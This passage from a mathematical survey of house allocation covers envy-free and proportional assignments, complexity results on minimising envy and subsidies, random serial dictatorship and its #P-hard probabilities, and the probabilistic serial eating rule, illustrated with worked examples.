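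4. If at least as many items as agents remain, go back to step 1. Otherwise, no envy-free assignment exists.

A group like the one in step 3 is called a Hall violator. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, one always exists when step 2 fails. The algorithm needs a minimal Hall violator, meaning one that contains no smaller one.

In the example, both agents have a line only to a. They share this one favourite, so they are a Hall violator and the algorithm deletes a. Agent 1 then has a line to b and agent 2 has a line to c, which gives the envy-free assignment.

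To find a minimal Hall violator, the algorithm takes a largest matching and starts with an unmatched agent. It adds every agent matched to one of that agent's favourites, then every agent matched to one of their favourites, and so on. Every favourite it reaches must be matched, because otherwise the agents along the chain could each move to the next item, and the matching could include the unmatched agent too. The group therefore has exactly one more agent than it has favourites.

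Deleting the group's favourites is safe because no envy-free assignment can use any of them. Suppose one did. Every group member with a favourite in use would have to receive one of those favourites, or they would envy someone who did. The other members have only unused favourites, and they cannot outnumber these items, or they would form a smaller Hall violator. But the whole group outnumbers its favourites, so the members who need a favourite in use must outnumber the favourites in use, and they cannot all receive one.

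This argument fails if the Hall violator is not minimal. Gan and colleagues give an example with three agents and four items, where "=" marks a tie:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > c = d > b |
| 2 | a > d > b > c |
| 3 | b > a > c = d |

Agents 1 and 2 are a minimal Hall violator, so the algorithm deletes a. It can then give c to agent 1, d to agent 2 and b to agent 3. All three agents are also a Hall violator, since their only favourites are a and b. But deleting both items would leave two items for three agents. If agent 1 preferred d to c, agents 1 and 2 would compete for d in the second round. Deleting d as well as a would leave only two items, so no envy-free assignment would exist.

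The envy-free assignment that the algorithm finds is at least as good for every agent as any other envy-free assignment. This is because the algorithm deletes only items that cannot be part of any envy-free assignment, and every agent gets one of its favourites among the remaining items.

Gan and colleagues also show that an envy-free assignment is likely to exist when there are many spare items. If rankings are strict and random, the probability approaches 1 as the number of agents n grows, provided there are at least c·n·ln n items for some constant c above 2.72. Suppose each agent draws a random value between 0 and 1 for each item. If exactly one agent values an item above 1 − 1/n, the planner can reserve it for that agent. Once every agent has such an item, nobody is envious, because everyone values their own item above 1 − 1/n and the other agents' items below it. With 100 agents and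 2,000 items, this argument gives a probability of at least 93 percent. People's real rankings tend to be more alike than random ones, so a planner may need more items.

If agents may go without an item, an envy-free assignment always exists, because nobody envies anyone when no items are assigned. *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* (2024) extends the deletion method to find an envy-free assignment that gives an item to as many agents as possible.

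### Minimising the number of envious agents

When everyone must get an item and no envy-free assignment exists, the planner can try to minimize the number of envious agents. This is easy with equal numbers of agents and items, because a standard matching algorithm can give as many agents as possible one of their favourites. With spare items, the planner must also choose which ones to leave unused, and the problem becomes hard.

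Kamiyama and colleagues prove that even approximate solutions are hard to find. Giving one agent its favourite item always keeps that agent free of envy, which achieves at least 1/n of the maximum number of envy-free agents. Guaranteeing 1/n^(1−γ) of the maximum is NP-hard for every constant γ > 0 if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. Roughly, the hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a small group of vertices with few edges leaving it from graphs in which nearly all the edges of every small group leave it. This is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under a different assumption, that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in subexponential time, no efficient algorithm can guarantee 1/n^γ of the maximum for some constant γ > 0.

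The proof is a reduction from maximum balanced biclique. The input to that problem is a graph whose edges each join a left vertex to a right vertex, and the task is to find the largest k for which some k left vertices all have edges to the same k right vertices. The reduction creates an agent for each left vertex, a numbered item for each right vertex and one extra item per agent. Each agent ranks the items in three groups:

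- first, the numbered items it has no edge to, with higher numbers before lower ones
- then the numbered items it has an edge to, all tied
- last, the extra items, in an order that is the same for every agent

If k left vertices in the graph all have edges to the same k right vertices, the planner can give each of those k agents one of those k items and give every other agent one of the extra items. The k agents are indifferent among the k items and prefer them to the extra ones, so none of them is envious.

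Conversely, if k agents are free of envy, where k is at least 2, none of them can hold an extra item, because that agent or another of the k would then be envious. If the k agents are ordered by their items' numbers, an agent in the first half does not envy anyone in the second half, although their items have higher numbers, so it must have an edge to each of those items. The agents in the first half and the items in the second half therefore give a solution of size about k/2 to the biclique problem. A good approximation for envy would give an approximation for bicliques that is worse by a factor of only about two.

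This proof needs ties. Madathil and colleagues left open whether minimising the number of envious agents is also hard with strict rankings.

The exact problem is NP-complete even when each agent divides the items into those it likes and those it doesn't. These preferences, called binary values, are rankings with two tied groups. Kamiyama and colleagues prove hardness by reducing from minimum coverage, the problem of choosing a given number of sets that together contain as few elements as possible.

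Madathil and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete when each agent likes at most two items. They reduce from clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices with an edge between every pair, on graphs where every vertex has the same number of edges. For each vertex, the reduction creates an item and an agent who likes only that item. For each edge, it creates an agent who likes the items of both endpoints. It also adds items that nobody likes, and there are k fewer of these than there are agents.

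At least k agents must then get vertex items, and it is optimal to give k of these items to the agents of the same vertices. The agent of every edge that touches one of these k vertices is then envious. Each vertex has d edges, so the number of envious agents is kd minus the number of edges between two of the k vertices, since kd counts those edges twice. This number is smallest, at kd − k(k − 1)/2, when the k vertices all have edges to each other. For example, if k and d are both 3, three such vertices make six agents envious, while any other three make at least seven envious.

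The table shows where the problem becomes hard with binary values.

| Restriction | Minimising the number of envious agents |
|---|---|
| Each agent likes exactly one item | Polynomial |
| Each agent likes at most two items | NP-complete |
| At most two agents like each item | Polynomial |
| At most three agents like each item | NP-complete |
| Items lie along a line, and each agent likes a stretch that starts at one end | Polynomial |
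| Few agents, few items, or few types of either | Fixed-parameter tractable |

When each agent likes exactly one item, using an item that t agents like makes t − 1 of them envious. The planner should therefore use the items that nobody likes first, then those that the fewest agents like. For instances with a small number of agents, n, Madathil and colleagues reduce the number of items to at most 2(n − 1) without affecting the answer, then try every set of n items. With ten agents, this leaves at most 18 items and 43,758 sets to try.

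Minimising the number of envious agents may put all the envy on one person. Madathil and colleagues give an example with four agents and four items:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d |
| 2 | a > b > c > d |
| 3 | b > c > d > a |
| 4 | c > d > a > b |

If agents 1, 3 and 4 get their favourites, only agent 2 is envious, but it envies the other three. If agents 1 to 4 get a, b, c and d in that order, three agents are envious, but each envies only one other. A planner might therefore minimise the largest number of others that any one agent envies. With spare items this is also NP-complete, even when each agent likes at most two items and the question is whether every agent can envy at most one other. A third option is to minimise total envy, the number of pairs in which one agent envies the other. *Fair Societies* reported in November 2025 that the complexity of this problem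 was unknown in general. With equal numbers of agents and items and strict rankings, all three problems are easy, because an agent who gets its fourth choice envies exactly three others.

### Small changes and items along a line

A planner who already has an assignment may want to reduce envy by moving only a few agents. *Fair Societies* shows that considering changes one at a time is not enough. In one example, five agents hold five of eight items, and every agent is envious. Withdrawing any one of three popular items and moving one or two agents leaves everyone envious, but withdrawing all three leaves nobody envious. The paper's algorithm therefore evaluates interacting changes together.

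The algorithm uses only rankings and also works for the other two measures of envy. Its running time is 3^(3q(d+1)), ignoring polynomial factors, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. The parameter q is the number of agents who may move, and d is a limit on both the number of items each agent lists and the number of lists each item appears on. If q is 2 and d is 3, the formula gives about 280 billion, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. In simulations with six agents and up to 11 items, though, most of the reduction in envy came from moving about three agents.

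*Fair Societies* also gives a fast algorithm for strict, complete rankings that are single-peaked, meaning that the items can be placed along a line so that each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Among agents who share a favourite, at most two can be free of envy. If the planner assigns the shared favourite, only the agent who receives it is free of envy. Otherwise, at most one agent with an item on each side of the favourite can be, because two agents with items on the same side would both prefer the item closer to the favourite.

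Freeing a second agent from envy therefore means leaving the shared favourite unused, along with any items that all these agents rank next in the same order. If an item is the favourite of only one agent, the algorithm first gives that agent the item. It then uses the spare items to free as many second agents as possible, starting with the groups that require leaving the fewest items unused. Its running time grows with the square of the number of items. It can also check whether any efficient assignment achieves the minimum number of envious agents.

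Agents may instead prefer items that lie further from their least favourite point. People choosing homes might have such preferences if they all wanted to live far from noise but disagreed about which source was worst. No assignment can then keep more than two agents free of envy, and an assignment with the fewest envious agents is easy to find.

### Proportional and equitable assignments

Proportionality is defined by numerical values, and the reduction from exact 3-set cover showed that deciding whether a proportional assignment exists is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the spare items, because an agent's fair share depends on which items the planner uses. If the share were 1/n of the agent's value for all the items, used and unused, each agent would have a fixed threshold, and a matching algorithm could check whether all agents can meet their thresholds at once.

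With binary values, an assignment is proportional exactly when it is envy-free. If an agent likes any of the assigned items, both standards require that it get an item it likes. If it likes none of them, it meets both automatically. Gan and colleagues' algorithm therefore also finds a proportional assignment whenever one exists. Maximising the number of agents who get their proportional share is still NP-complete, because it is the same as minimising the number of envious agents.

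An assignment is equitable if all agents place the same value on the items they receive. Kamiyama and colleagues show that finding one is easy. With n agents and m items, there are at most n·m different values. For each value, their algorithm connects each agent to every item that the agent values at exactly that amount, then checks whether a matching can give every agent an item.

Kamiyama and colleagues left open how hard it is to find the assignment with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest values that agents place on their own items. A small change to the same method solves this in polynomial time. The planner tries every pair of values as lower and upper limits, keeps only the lines whose values fall within them, and chooses the closest pair for which some matching gives every agent an item. Both methods require the planner to compare one agent's values with another's. An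 equitable assignment can also be bad for everyone, for example if each agent gets an item it considers worthless.

### Envy between neighbours in a network

People may envy only those they know. A student, for example, may compare rooms only with friends. Researchers model this with a network in which agents can envy only their neighbours, and usually assume equal numbers of agents and items. Rankings are enough to decide whether an assignment can avoid all envy between neighbours, but Inamdar, Jain and Pandey (2026) use numerical values in *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations*. They measure an agent's envy of a neighbour by how much more the agent values the neighbour's item than its own, and seek the assignment with the least total envy.

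This problem is NP-hard even if no agent has more than one neighbour, which Inamdar and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Beynier and colleagues. It is also NP-hard on general networks when there are only two types of item, one that everyone values at 1 and one that everyone values at 0. The proof reduces from minimum bisection, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into halves with as few edges as possible between them. If half the items are worth 1, the agents who receive them form one half, and each edge between the halves adds exactly one unit of envy.

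With binary values and at most one neighbour per agent, Inamdar and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that leaves at most one unit of envy in total. Among any three items, there are always two that a pair of neighbours can divide without envy, so the algorithm can assign items to one pair after another this way until only two items remain for the last pair. If some agent has no neighbours, the last pair can choose from three items and that agent takes the one left over, so no envy remains. One unit of envy is sometimes unavoidable. For example, if every agent has a neighbour and everyone likes all the items except one, whoever gets that item envies their neighbour.

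Larger networks can also be manageable if there are few types of item and every connection involves at least one of a small group of central agents. The algorithm tries every combination of item types for the central agents. With five central agents and three types of item, there are only 243 combinations. The other agents are connected only to central agents, so once a combination is fixed, the envy that each of them feels or causes depends only on its own item, and a matching algorithm can assign their items. A similar algorithm works if removing a few agents leaves a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

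The problem takes about 2ⁿ steps, ignoring polynomial factors, if all the items are different, the network is a tree, and the values are whole numbers that are not too large.

### Paying agents to remove envy

Payments can also remove envy, if the planner has money and agents can put a monetary value on each item. Each agent compares its own item and payment with those of every other agent. In the example with two agents, suppose agent 1 values a, b and c at 10, 7 and 0, while agent 2 values them at 12, 0 and 7. The planner can give a to agent 2 and b to agent 1, and pay agent 1 three units. Agent 1 then has a total of 10, equal to its value for a, and agent 2 prefers a to b plus three units, so neither envies the other. This assignment is efficient, and the items are worth 19 in total to the agents who get them, compared with 14 if a stays unused.

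*The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on Halpern and Shah's result that payments can remove all envy exactly when the agents could not raise their total value by exchanging the items they hold. If a ring of agents could raise their total value by trading, payments would fail because paying one agent reduces its envy but increases the envy of the agent who wants its item by the same amount. An assignment with the highest total value always meets Halpern and Shah's condition, and the Hungarian method finds one.

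With binary values, total payments of n − 1 are always enough, because no agent needs more than one unit and at least one agent needs nothing. The full n − 1 may be necessary, for example if there are n items and every agent likes only the same one.

Finding the smallest total payment is NP-complete even with binary values. Dai and colleagues reduce from minimum k-union, also called minimum coverage. The problem is hard because one payment can make others necessary. If an agent gets an item it dislikes and a payment of one unit, any other agent that likes that item values the two together at 2. That agent then needs a payment too, even if it already has an item it likes.

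When values are binary, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agent types, where agents of the same type like the same items. Dai and colleagues also solve it in polynomial time for any values if there are only two agent types. As Madathil and colleagues describe, Choo and colleagues had already shown that the general problem is NP-hard but easy when all agents have the same values or the number of spare items is fixed.

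Minimising payments can bring back the waste that payments were meant to avoid. In the example with two agents, the cheapest solution is to leave item a unused and pay nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that when values are binary and some payment is unavoidable, every assignment that minimises the total payment is efficient.

A housing authority may also have to assign homes before it knows which others will become available. *Online House Allocation with Subsidy* (Teh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who receives items one at a time and must discard any that the agents don't currently hold. After each arrival, the planner can always restore an assignment in which payments could remove all envy. This requires moving agents along only a single chain, but the chain may have to include a large share of them. Even with two agents and four items, however, no method can keep the total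 payment within a fixed multiple of the smallest total possible with hindsight. With at most one spare item, the planner can achieve that smallest total.

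## Random serial dictatorship: easy to run, hard to calculate

One way to deal with envy, besides leaving contested items unused, is random serial dictatorship (RSD), in which the agents choose in a uniformly random order. Universities often assign dormitory rooms this way, and Amsterdam uses the rule to place students in secondary schools (Basteck 2025, *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*). RSD is easy to run, but the chances it gives each agent are much harder to calculate.

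Unless stated otherwise, there are as many items as agents, and all rankings are strict and complete.

### The chances in a small example

In the running example, A ranks a > b > c, B ranks b > a > c and C ranks a > c > b. Each of the six orders has a probability of 1/6. A gets a under three of them, b under one and c under two. Counting in the same way for B and C gives the probability matrix:

| Agent | a | b | c |
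|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| B | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| C | 3/6 | 0 | 3/6 |

RSD is ex post efficient and strategyproof, because serial dictatorship is efficient and strategyproof under every order. Agents with identical rankings have the same chance of getting each item, a property called equal treatment of equals. RSD is also SD proportional. Each agent has a k/n chance of being among the first k to choose, in which case it gets one of its top k items, so its chance of getting one of them is at least k/n.

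But RSD is not SD envy-free. A has a 4/6 chance of getting a or b, while B has a 5/6 chance. If a, b and c are worth 100, 90 and 0 to A, then A values its own share at 65 and B's at 75. As long as c is worth nothing to A, A envies B whenever b is worth more than three quarters as much as a.

A can prefer B's share even though A cannot gain by reporting B's ranking, because reporting it would not give A the share that B has now. The two would compete for b, and each would get it with a chance of 3/6. B's chance of b is as high as 5/6 only because A goes for a first. Many people nevertheless expect the rule to be envy-free. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* that even Wikipedia's article on the rule used to describe it that way.

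### How large the envy can be

Connor and colleagues measure envy by dividing an agent's expected value for another agent's share by its expected value for its own. Values cannot be negative. In the running example, this ratio approaches 5/4 as A's value for b approaches its value for a.

A short argument shows that the ratio is never above 2. We pair each order in which A chooses before B with the order in which the two have swapped places:

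| A before B | A gets | B gets | Places swapped | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | a | b | B, A, C | a | b |
| A, C, B | a | b | B, C, A | c | b |
| C, A, B | b | c | C, B, A | c | b |

When A chooses before B, A likes its own item at least as much as B's, since B's item was still available at A's turn. A also likes its item from the original order at least as much as the one B gets when the two swap places. In the swapped order, the agents who were ahead of A are ahead of B and take the same items, so B chooses from the same set that A did. Over each pair of orders, B's two items are therefore worth at most twice as much to A as A's own two.

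This argument leaves out what A gets when it chooses after B. In the second row, A gets c in that case, and the ratio for that pair of orders can come close to 2. In the other two rows, the ratio is at most 1.

In July 2026, Connor and colleagues proved that the ratio over all the orders is at most √2 (about 1.414). Feldman and colleagues had already found a series of instances whose ratios approach √2, so the bound cannot be improved. The proof tracks where A and B stand among the other agents and turns the search for the worst case into a continuous optimisation problem. The same bound holds when the numbers of agents and items differ, as long as each agent gets at most one item.

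If there are enough items for several rounds of choosing, the result depends on whether the planner draws a new order for each round. When an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items, the worst ratio is still √2 with new orders. It rises to between 1.5 and about 1.707 with a single order, because an agent who chooses late in one round chooses late in all of them. When items can lose value in combination, as a second bicycle does for someone who already has one, the worst ratio is between 2.19 and 2.41 with new orders and between 2.25 and 2.71 with a single order.

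### Why calculating a chance is #P-complete

Even with 20 agents, there are too many orders to go through one by one. Tracking only which agents have chosen and which items are gone reduces the work, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. In their 2013 paper on RSD, Aziz and colleagues outline a proof that calculating a chance is #P-complete, which is strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. They show that a fast method for calculating chances could also solve a counting problem known to be #P-complete.

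Let h be agent i's favourite item. Agent i gets h if everyone who chooses earlier takes something else. Let sⱼ be the number of groups of j other agents who could all have an item they prefer to h at the same time. If such a group chooses before i, there are j! ways to order the group and (n − j − 1)! ways to order the agents after i. The outline therefore gives i's chance of h as

(1/n!) · Σ sⱼ · j! · (n − j − 1)!, where j runs from 0 to n − 1.

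For A's chance of getting a in the running example, s₀ = 1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, because B alone can have something better than a, while C cannot. The formula gives (2 + 1)/6, which matches the 3/6 in the matrix.

The reduction needs to go the other way, from the chances to the numbers sⱼ. A single chance gives one equation with n unknowns. To obtain more equations, Aziz and colleagues add k copies of agent i, together with k new items that everyone ranks last. Agent i must now also choose before all its copies, which changes (n − j − 1)! to (n − j − 1 + k)!. In the example, adding zero, one and two copies of A gives:

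- 2s₀ + s₁ + 2s₂ = 3
- 6s₀ + 2s₁ + 2s₂ = 8
- 24s₀ + 6s₁ + 4s₂ = 30

The right-hand sides are the numbers of orders that give a to A, out of 6, 24 and 120. The only solution is s₀ = 1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.

The same method works for any number of agents. If we divide the coefficients of each sⱼ by j! and write the columns in reverse order, the entry in row r and column c is (r + c − 2)!. Roland Bacher proved that the determinant of this table is never zero, so the equations have exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly. A fast method for calculating chances would therefore let us find every sⱼ quickly. Their sum is the number of groups of agents who can all be matched to items they prefer to h. Colbourn, Provan and Vertigan proved that counting these groups is #P-complete.

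One step of this outline fails in some instances. It assumes that if the members of a group could all get items they prefer to h at the same time, none of them will take h, whatever order they choose in. Suppose agent 1 ranks x > y > h, agent 2 ranks x > h > y and agent 3 ranks h first. Agents 1 and 2 could get y and x respectively, which they prefer to h. But if agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 second, agent 1 takes x and agent 2 takes h. The formula gives agent 3 a probability of 1 of getting h, but the true probability is 5/6.

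The result still holds, because Saban and Sethuraman proved it independently. Aziz and colleagues also use the technique for voting, where the problem does not arise. In that version of RSD, voters in a random order narrow down a list of candidates, each keeping only their favorites among those left. The reduction counts the groups of voters who together eliminate every candidate except one, and each group does so whatever order its members choose in.

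Even deciding whether an agent's chance of getting an item is at least q is NP-hard, because repeated answers to that question would reveal the exact chance, which is hard to calculate. Every chance is a whole number divided by n!, so each answer can halve the range of possible values until only one remains. With 20 agents, 62 questions are enough. By contrast, it is easy to decide whether a complete assignment can occur under RSD, since it can occur exactly when it is Pareto optimal.

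### Estimating a chance by drawing orders

Most people who want to know an agent's chance of getting an item would be satisfied with a good estimate, which they can get by running RSD many times and counting how often the agent gets the item. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true chance with probability at least 1 − δ. That is about 18,400 runs for an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, whether there are ten agents or 10,000. With 100 agents and 100 items, a computer can easily do the roughly 64,500 runs that are enough to estimate all 10,000 chances within 0.01 at once, with the same confidence.

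An error of 0.01 is too large when the true chance is tiny. In the running example, B gets c only if the agents choose in the order C, A, B. An outcome can also depend on a single order when there are more agents. Suppose the items are x₁ to xₙ₋₁ and o. Each agent j below n ranks x₁ > x₂ > … > xⱼ > o and then the remaining items, while agent n ranks o last. If the agents choose in the order 1, 2, …, n, each agent j below n takes xⱼ and agent n is left with o. In any other order, either agent n chooses before the last turn and takes an x item, or some agent j finds x₁ to xⱼ already gone and takes o. So agent n's chance of o is exactly 1/n!. With 20 agents, 18,400 draws would almost certainly give an estimate of 0, which is within 0.01 of the truth but doesn't show that agent 20 can get o.

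Even estimating the chance within a fixed ratio, such as between half and twice its true value, is hard. Such an estimate must be 0 when the true chance is 0 and positive otherwise, so we could use it to determine whether any order gives the agent the item. Saban and Sethuraman proved that this question is NP-complete, and they conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good ratio if P ≠ NP. The same is true of algorithms that use random numbers, under a slightly stronger assumption.

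*Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Caragiannis and Homrighausen, 2024) shows that it is easier to estimate the agents' expected total value within a fixed ratio. Each of the n agents chooses first with probability 1/n, so it gets its favourite item with at least that probability. The expected total is therefore at least 1/n of the highest possible total, so it cannot depend mainly on very rare events. To estimate it within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability 1 − δ, on the order of (n/ε²)·ln(1/δ) draws are sufficient and necessary.

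The expected total is still #P-hard to calculate exactly, because with suitably chosen values, every agent's chance of getting each item can be read off it. In the running example, let A value a, b and c at 10⁸, 10⁷ and 10⁶, let B value b, a and c at 10⁵, 10⁴ and 10³, and let C value a, c and b at 100, 10 and 1. Added up over the six orders, the total value is 312,501,330. The first three digits count the orders in which A gets a, b and c, and the other six give the same counts for B and C, with the items in the order listed above. Caragiannis and Homrighausen use powers of two, spaced widely enough that this works for any number of agents.

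They also study the case where agents and items are points and each agent wants the nearest item. A simple average can need exponentially many draws here, because a few rare orders may produce extremely large distances. A better method divides the draws into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It needs at most on the order of (n³/ε²)·ln(1/δ) draws in total.

### When few agents differ or few items exist

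Exact calculation is feasible when many agents have the same ranking. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c and agent 3 ranks b > a > c. With probability 1/3, agent 3 chooses first and takes b. Otherwise agent 1 or 2 takes a, and it doesn't matter which, so we don't need to list all six orders. The two remaining agents both want b, and agent 3 is equally likely to choose before or after the other, so its chance of getting b is 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

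*Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) turns this idea into an algorithm. Agents with the same ranking form a type. At each step, the algorithm records how many agents of each type have yet to choose and which item each type would take next. Many orders lead to the same record, but the algorithm calculates the rest of the process only once for each.

The running time is on the order of T·m^(2T+1) for T types and m items, plus the time to read the rankings. It is polynomial for any fixed number of types, but the exponent grows with T. For 100 items, a more precise form of the bound gives about ten billion steps for two types and more than 10²⁰ for five. Aziz and Mestre left open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of types.

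They do prove that it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of items, since a few items allow only a limited number of rankings. Their bound on the running time for m items is m^(m^m), which is about 7.6 trillion for three items. With so few items, it is quicker to list every possible sequence of the first three agents to choose, because nobody after them gets anything. With 100 agents, there are 970,200 such sequences.

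### Testing whether a given matrix is ex post efficient

A planner may start with a probability matrix instead of a mechanism. For example, flatmates may have agreed what share of the year each will spend in each room, and want to carry out the agreement using only efficient assignments. They can do this exactly when the matrix is ex post efficient.

Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues (2014), in *Structure and complexity of ex post efficient random assignments*, prove that testing whether a matrix is ex post efficient is NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a short proof, because every such matrix is a mixture of at most n² + 1 Pareto optimal assignments. Finding such a mixture is NP-hard, even when one is known to exist.

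The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable has an agent and one copy of that agent for each clause. Each of these agents shares two items, a plus and a minus, with a partner, and the matrix gives both of them a 1/2 chance of each item. An agent who holds its plus represents a true variable. The rankings ensure that any mixture in which an agent and its copies disagree includes an assignment with a trading cycle. A false clause also creates a trading cycle, but only in assignments where a separate control agent holds its plus. If some setting of the variables makes every clause true, the planner can toss a coin between the assignment for that setting and its mirror image, in which every agent swaps items with its partner. The control agent holds its minus in the mirror image, so false clauses there create no trading cycle.

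The test cannot rely only on which chances are zero. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d, while agents 3 and 4 rank b > a > d > c. RSD produces this matrix:

| Agents | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 and 4, each | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

If the two pairs exchange their chances, the new matrix still has no zero entries, but it is not ex post efficient. In a Pareto optimal assignment, if agent 1 or 2 holds d, the other must hold c, because otherwise the holder of d would swap with whichever of agents 3 and 4 held c. In the new matrix, agents 1 and 2 have a total chance of 10/12 of holding d but only 2/12 of holding c.

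Even for RSD's own matrix, a planner who calculates the matrix first and then applies a standard method for turning it into a lottery may end up with an inefficient assignment. This never happens when the planner simply runs RSD. In the example, all the chances are positive, so one lottery that produces the matrix includes the assignment that gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2, a to agent 3 and d to agent 4. Agents 1 and 3 would then want to swap.

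Aziz and colleagues call a matrix robust ex post efficient if every mixture that produces it contains only Pareto optimal assignments. This stronger property does depend only on which chances are zero, and they can test it in polynomial time when the number of agent types is fixed. A matrix that gives every agent a 1/n chance of every item has the property only if all the agents have the same ranking. They leave open how hard it is to test whether that matrix is ex post efficient in the ordinary sense.

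### Whether other mechanisms have the same properties

In 2001, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that with three agents and three items, RSD is the only mechanism that is ex post efficient, strategyproof and treats equals equally. Two mechanisms count as the same if they always give the same probability matrix. For more than two decades, researchers tried to extend the result to more agents and items.

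In *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023), Brandt, Greger and Romen reduced a slightly stronger conjecture to finding the rank of a matrix with about 5.3 million columns for four agents and 622 billion for five. Earlier versions of their paper reported a computer proof for up to five agents, but they withdrew the proof because they doubted the program. Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers then constructed other mechanisms with all three properties whenever there are at least five agents and five items.

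Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) settled the remaining cases in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. If there are at least two agents and two items, and everyone prefers any item to nothing, RSD is the only rule with all three properties exactly when there are at most three agents, regardless of the number of items, or exactly four agents and four items.

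An example with four agents and two items shows how another mechanism can exist. Agents 1 and 2 prefer a to b, while agents 3 and 4 prefer b to a. Under RSD, each agent has a 5/12 chance of getting their favourite and a 1/12 chance of getting the other item. A planner could instead pick one agent from each pair at random and give each of them their favourite, so that every agent has a 1/2 chance of getting their favourite. The other mechanism does this whenever the agents split evenly and uses RSD otherwise.

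The new mechanism is ex post efficient and strategyproof, and it treats equals equally. Each agent has a 1/2 chance of getting an item whatever it reports, so lying can only change which item it is likely to get. An agent who lies when the split is even joins the other pair, and its chance of getting its true favourite falls from 1/2 to 1/6. When the split is three to one, an agent in the larger group could lie to make it even, but would then have no chance of getting its favourite. With three agents and two items, the planner cannot choose the chances in this way. If one agent's favourite differs from the other two's, efficiency means that this agent can get only its favourite, and the other chances follow from equal treatment.

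The new mechanism is better than RSD for all four agents when they split evenly, and identical to RSD otherwise. So when other mechanisms also satisfy the three properties, they are not necessarily worse than RSD.

Researchers have looked for further conditions that would single out RSD in every case. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that several natural ones are not enough, including non-bossiness, which requires that agents cannot change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. Basteck proves that replacing strategyproofness with a stronger condition, probabilistic monotonicity, is enough. Under this condition, an assignment cannot become less likely when rankings change, as long as no agent starts to prefer another item to what they receive in that assignment. RSD meets the condition because any order of agents that produced the assignment before the change still produces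 it afterwards.

The new mechanism for four agents violates probabilistic monotonicity. When all four prefer a to b, the assignment that gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 is chosen with probability 1/12. If agents 3 and 4 then switch to preferring b, this assignment is no worse for anyone, but its probability falls to 0. Here, probabilistic monotonicity rules out a change that would benefit every agent, so it is a questionable requirement for a planner who cares mainly about the agents' welfare.

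In another characterisation, Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan prove that RSD is the only symmetric and efficient rule that is obviously strategyproof. A rule is obviously strategyproof if, at any point where an agent might deviate from the truth, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of deviating. RSD has this property when agents take turns choosing from the remaining items. When they submit lists in advance, as students in Amsterdam do, RSD is still strategyproof but not obviously so.

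Some procedures that look different from RSD give each agent the same chances of getting each item. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Knuth, proved this for a planner who gives out the items at random and then lets the agents trade by top trading cycles. Sophie Bade later extended the result to every deterministic mechanism that is efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy, provided the planner assigns the agents' roles at random. Calculating the chances under any of these procedures is therefore as hard as under RSD.

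The three-agent result also shows that an ex post efficient and strategyproof mechanism cannot always avoid envy like A's envy of B in the running example. An SD envy-free mechanism always treats equals equally, so if it were also ex post efficient and strategyproof, it would have to be RSD. But RSD is not SD envy-free, as A's share shows. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that, with four or more agents, no strategyproof mechanism that treats equals equally can be ordinally efficient. Their alternative, the probabilistic serial rule, is ordinally efficient and SD envy-free, but agents can sometimes gain by lying.

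## The probabilistic serial rule: fair and efficient lotteries from rankings alone

Under RSD, agents may envy each other's chances before the draw, and calculating those chances can be infeasible. The probabilistic serial rule, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001), instead starts by calculating a probability matrix from the rankings, which is easy. It then draws an assignment at random so that each agent gets each item with the probability in the matrix.

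As before, there are as many items as agents, and rankings are strict and complete, unless stated otherwise.

### Eating at equal speed

The rule treats each item as one unit of probability, like a loaf of bread. All the agents start eating at the same time, each at a rate of one loaf per hour. Each agent always eats its favourite among the items that haven't run out. After an hour everything is gone, and the fraction of an item that an agent has eaten is the agent's chance of receiving it.

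In the running example, A ranks a > b > c, B ranks b > a > c and C ranks a > c > b:

| Time in hours | A eats | B eats | C eats | Item that runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a | b | a | a |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | b | b | c | b |
| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c | c |

Adding up what each agent has eaten gives the probability matrix:

| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
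| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

RSD gives C the same chances, but it gives A only a 1/6 chance of b and B a 5/6 chance.

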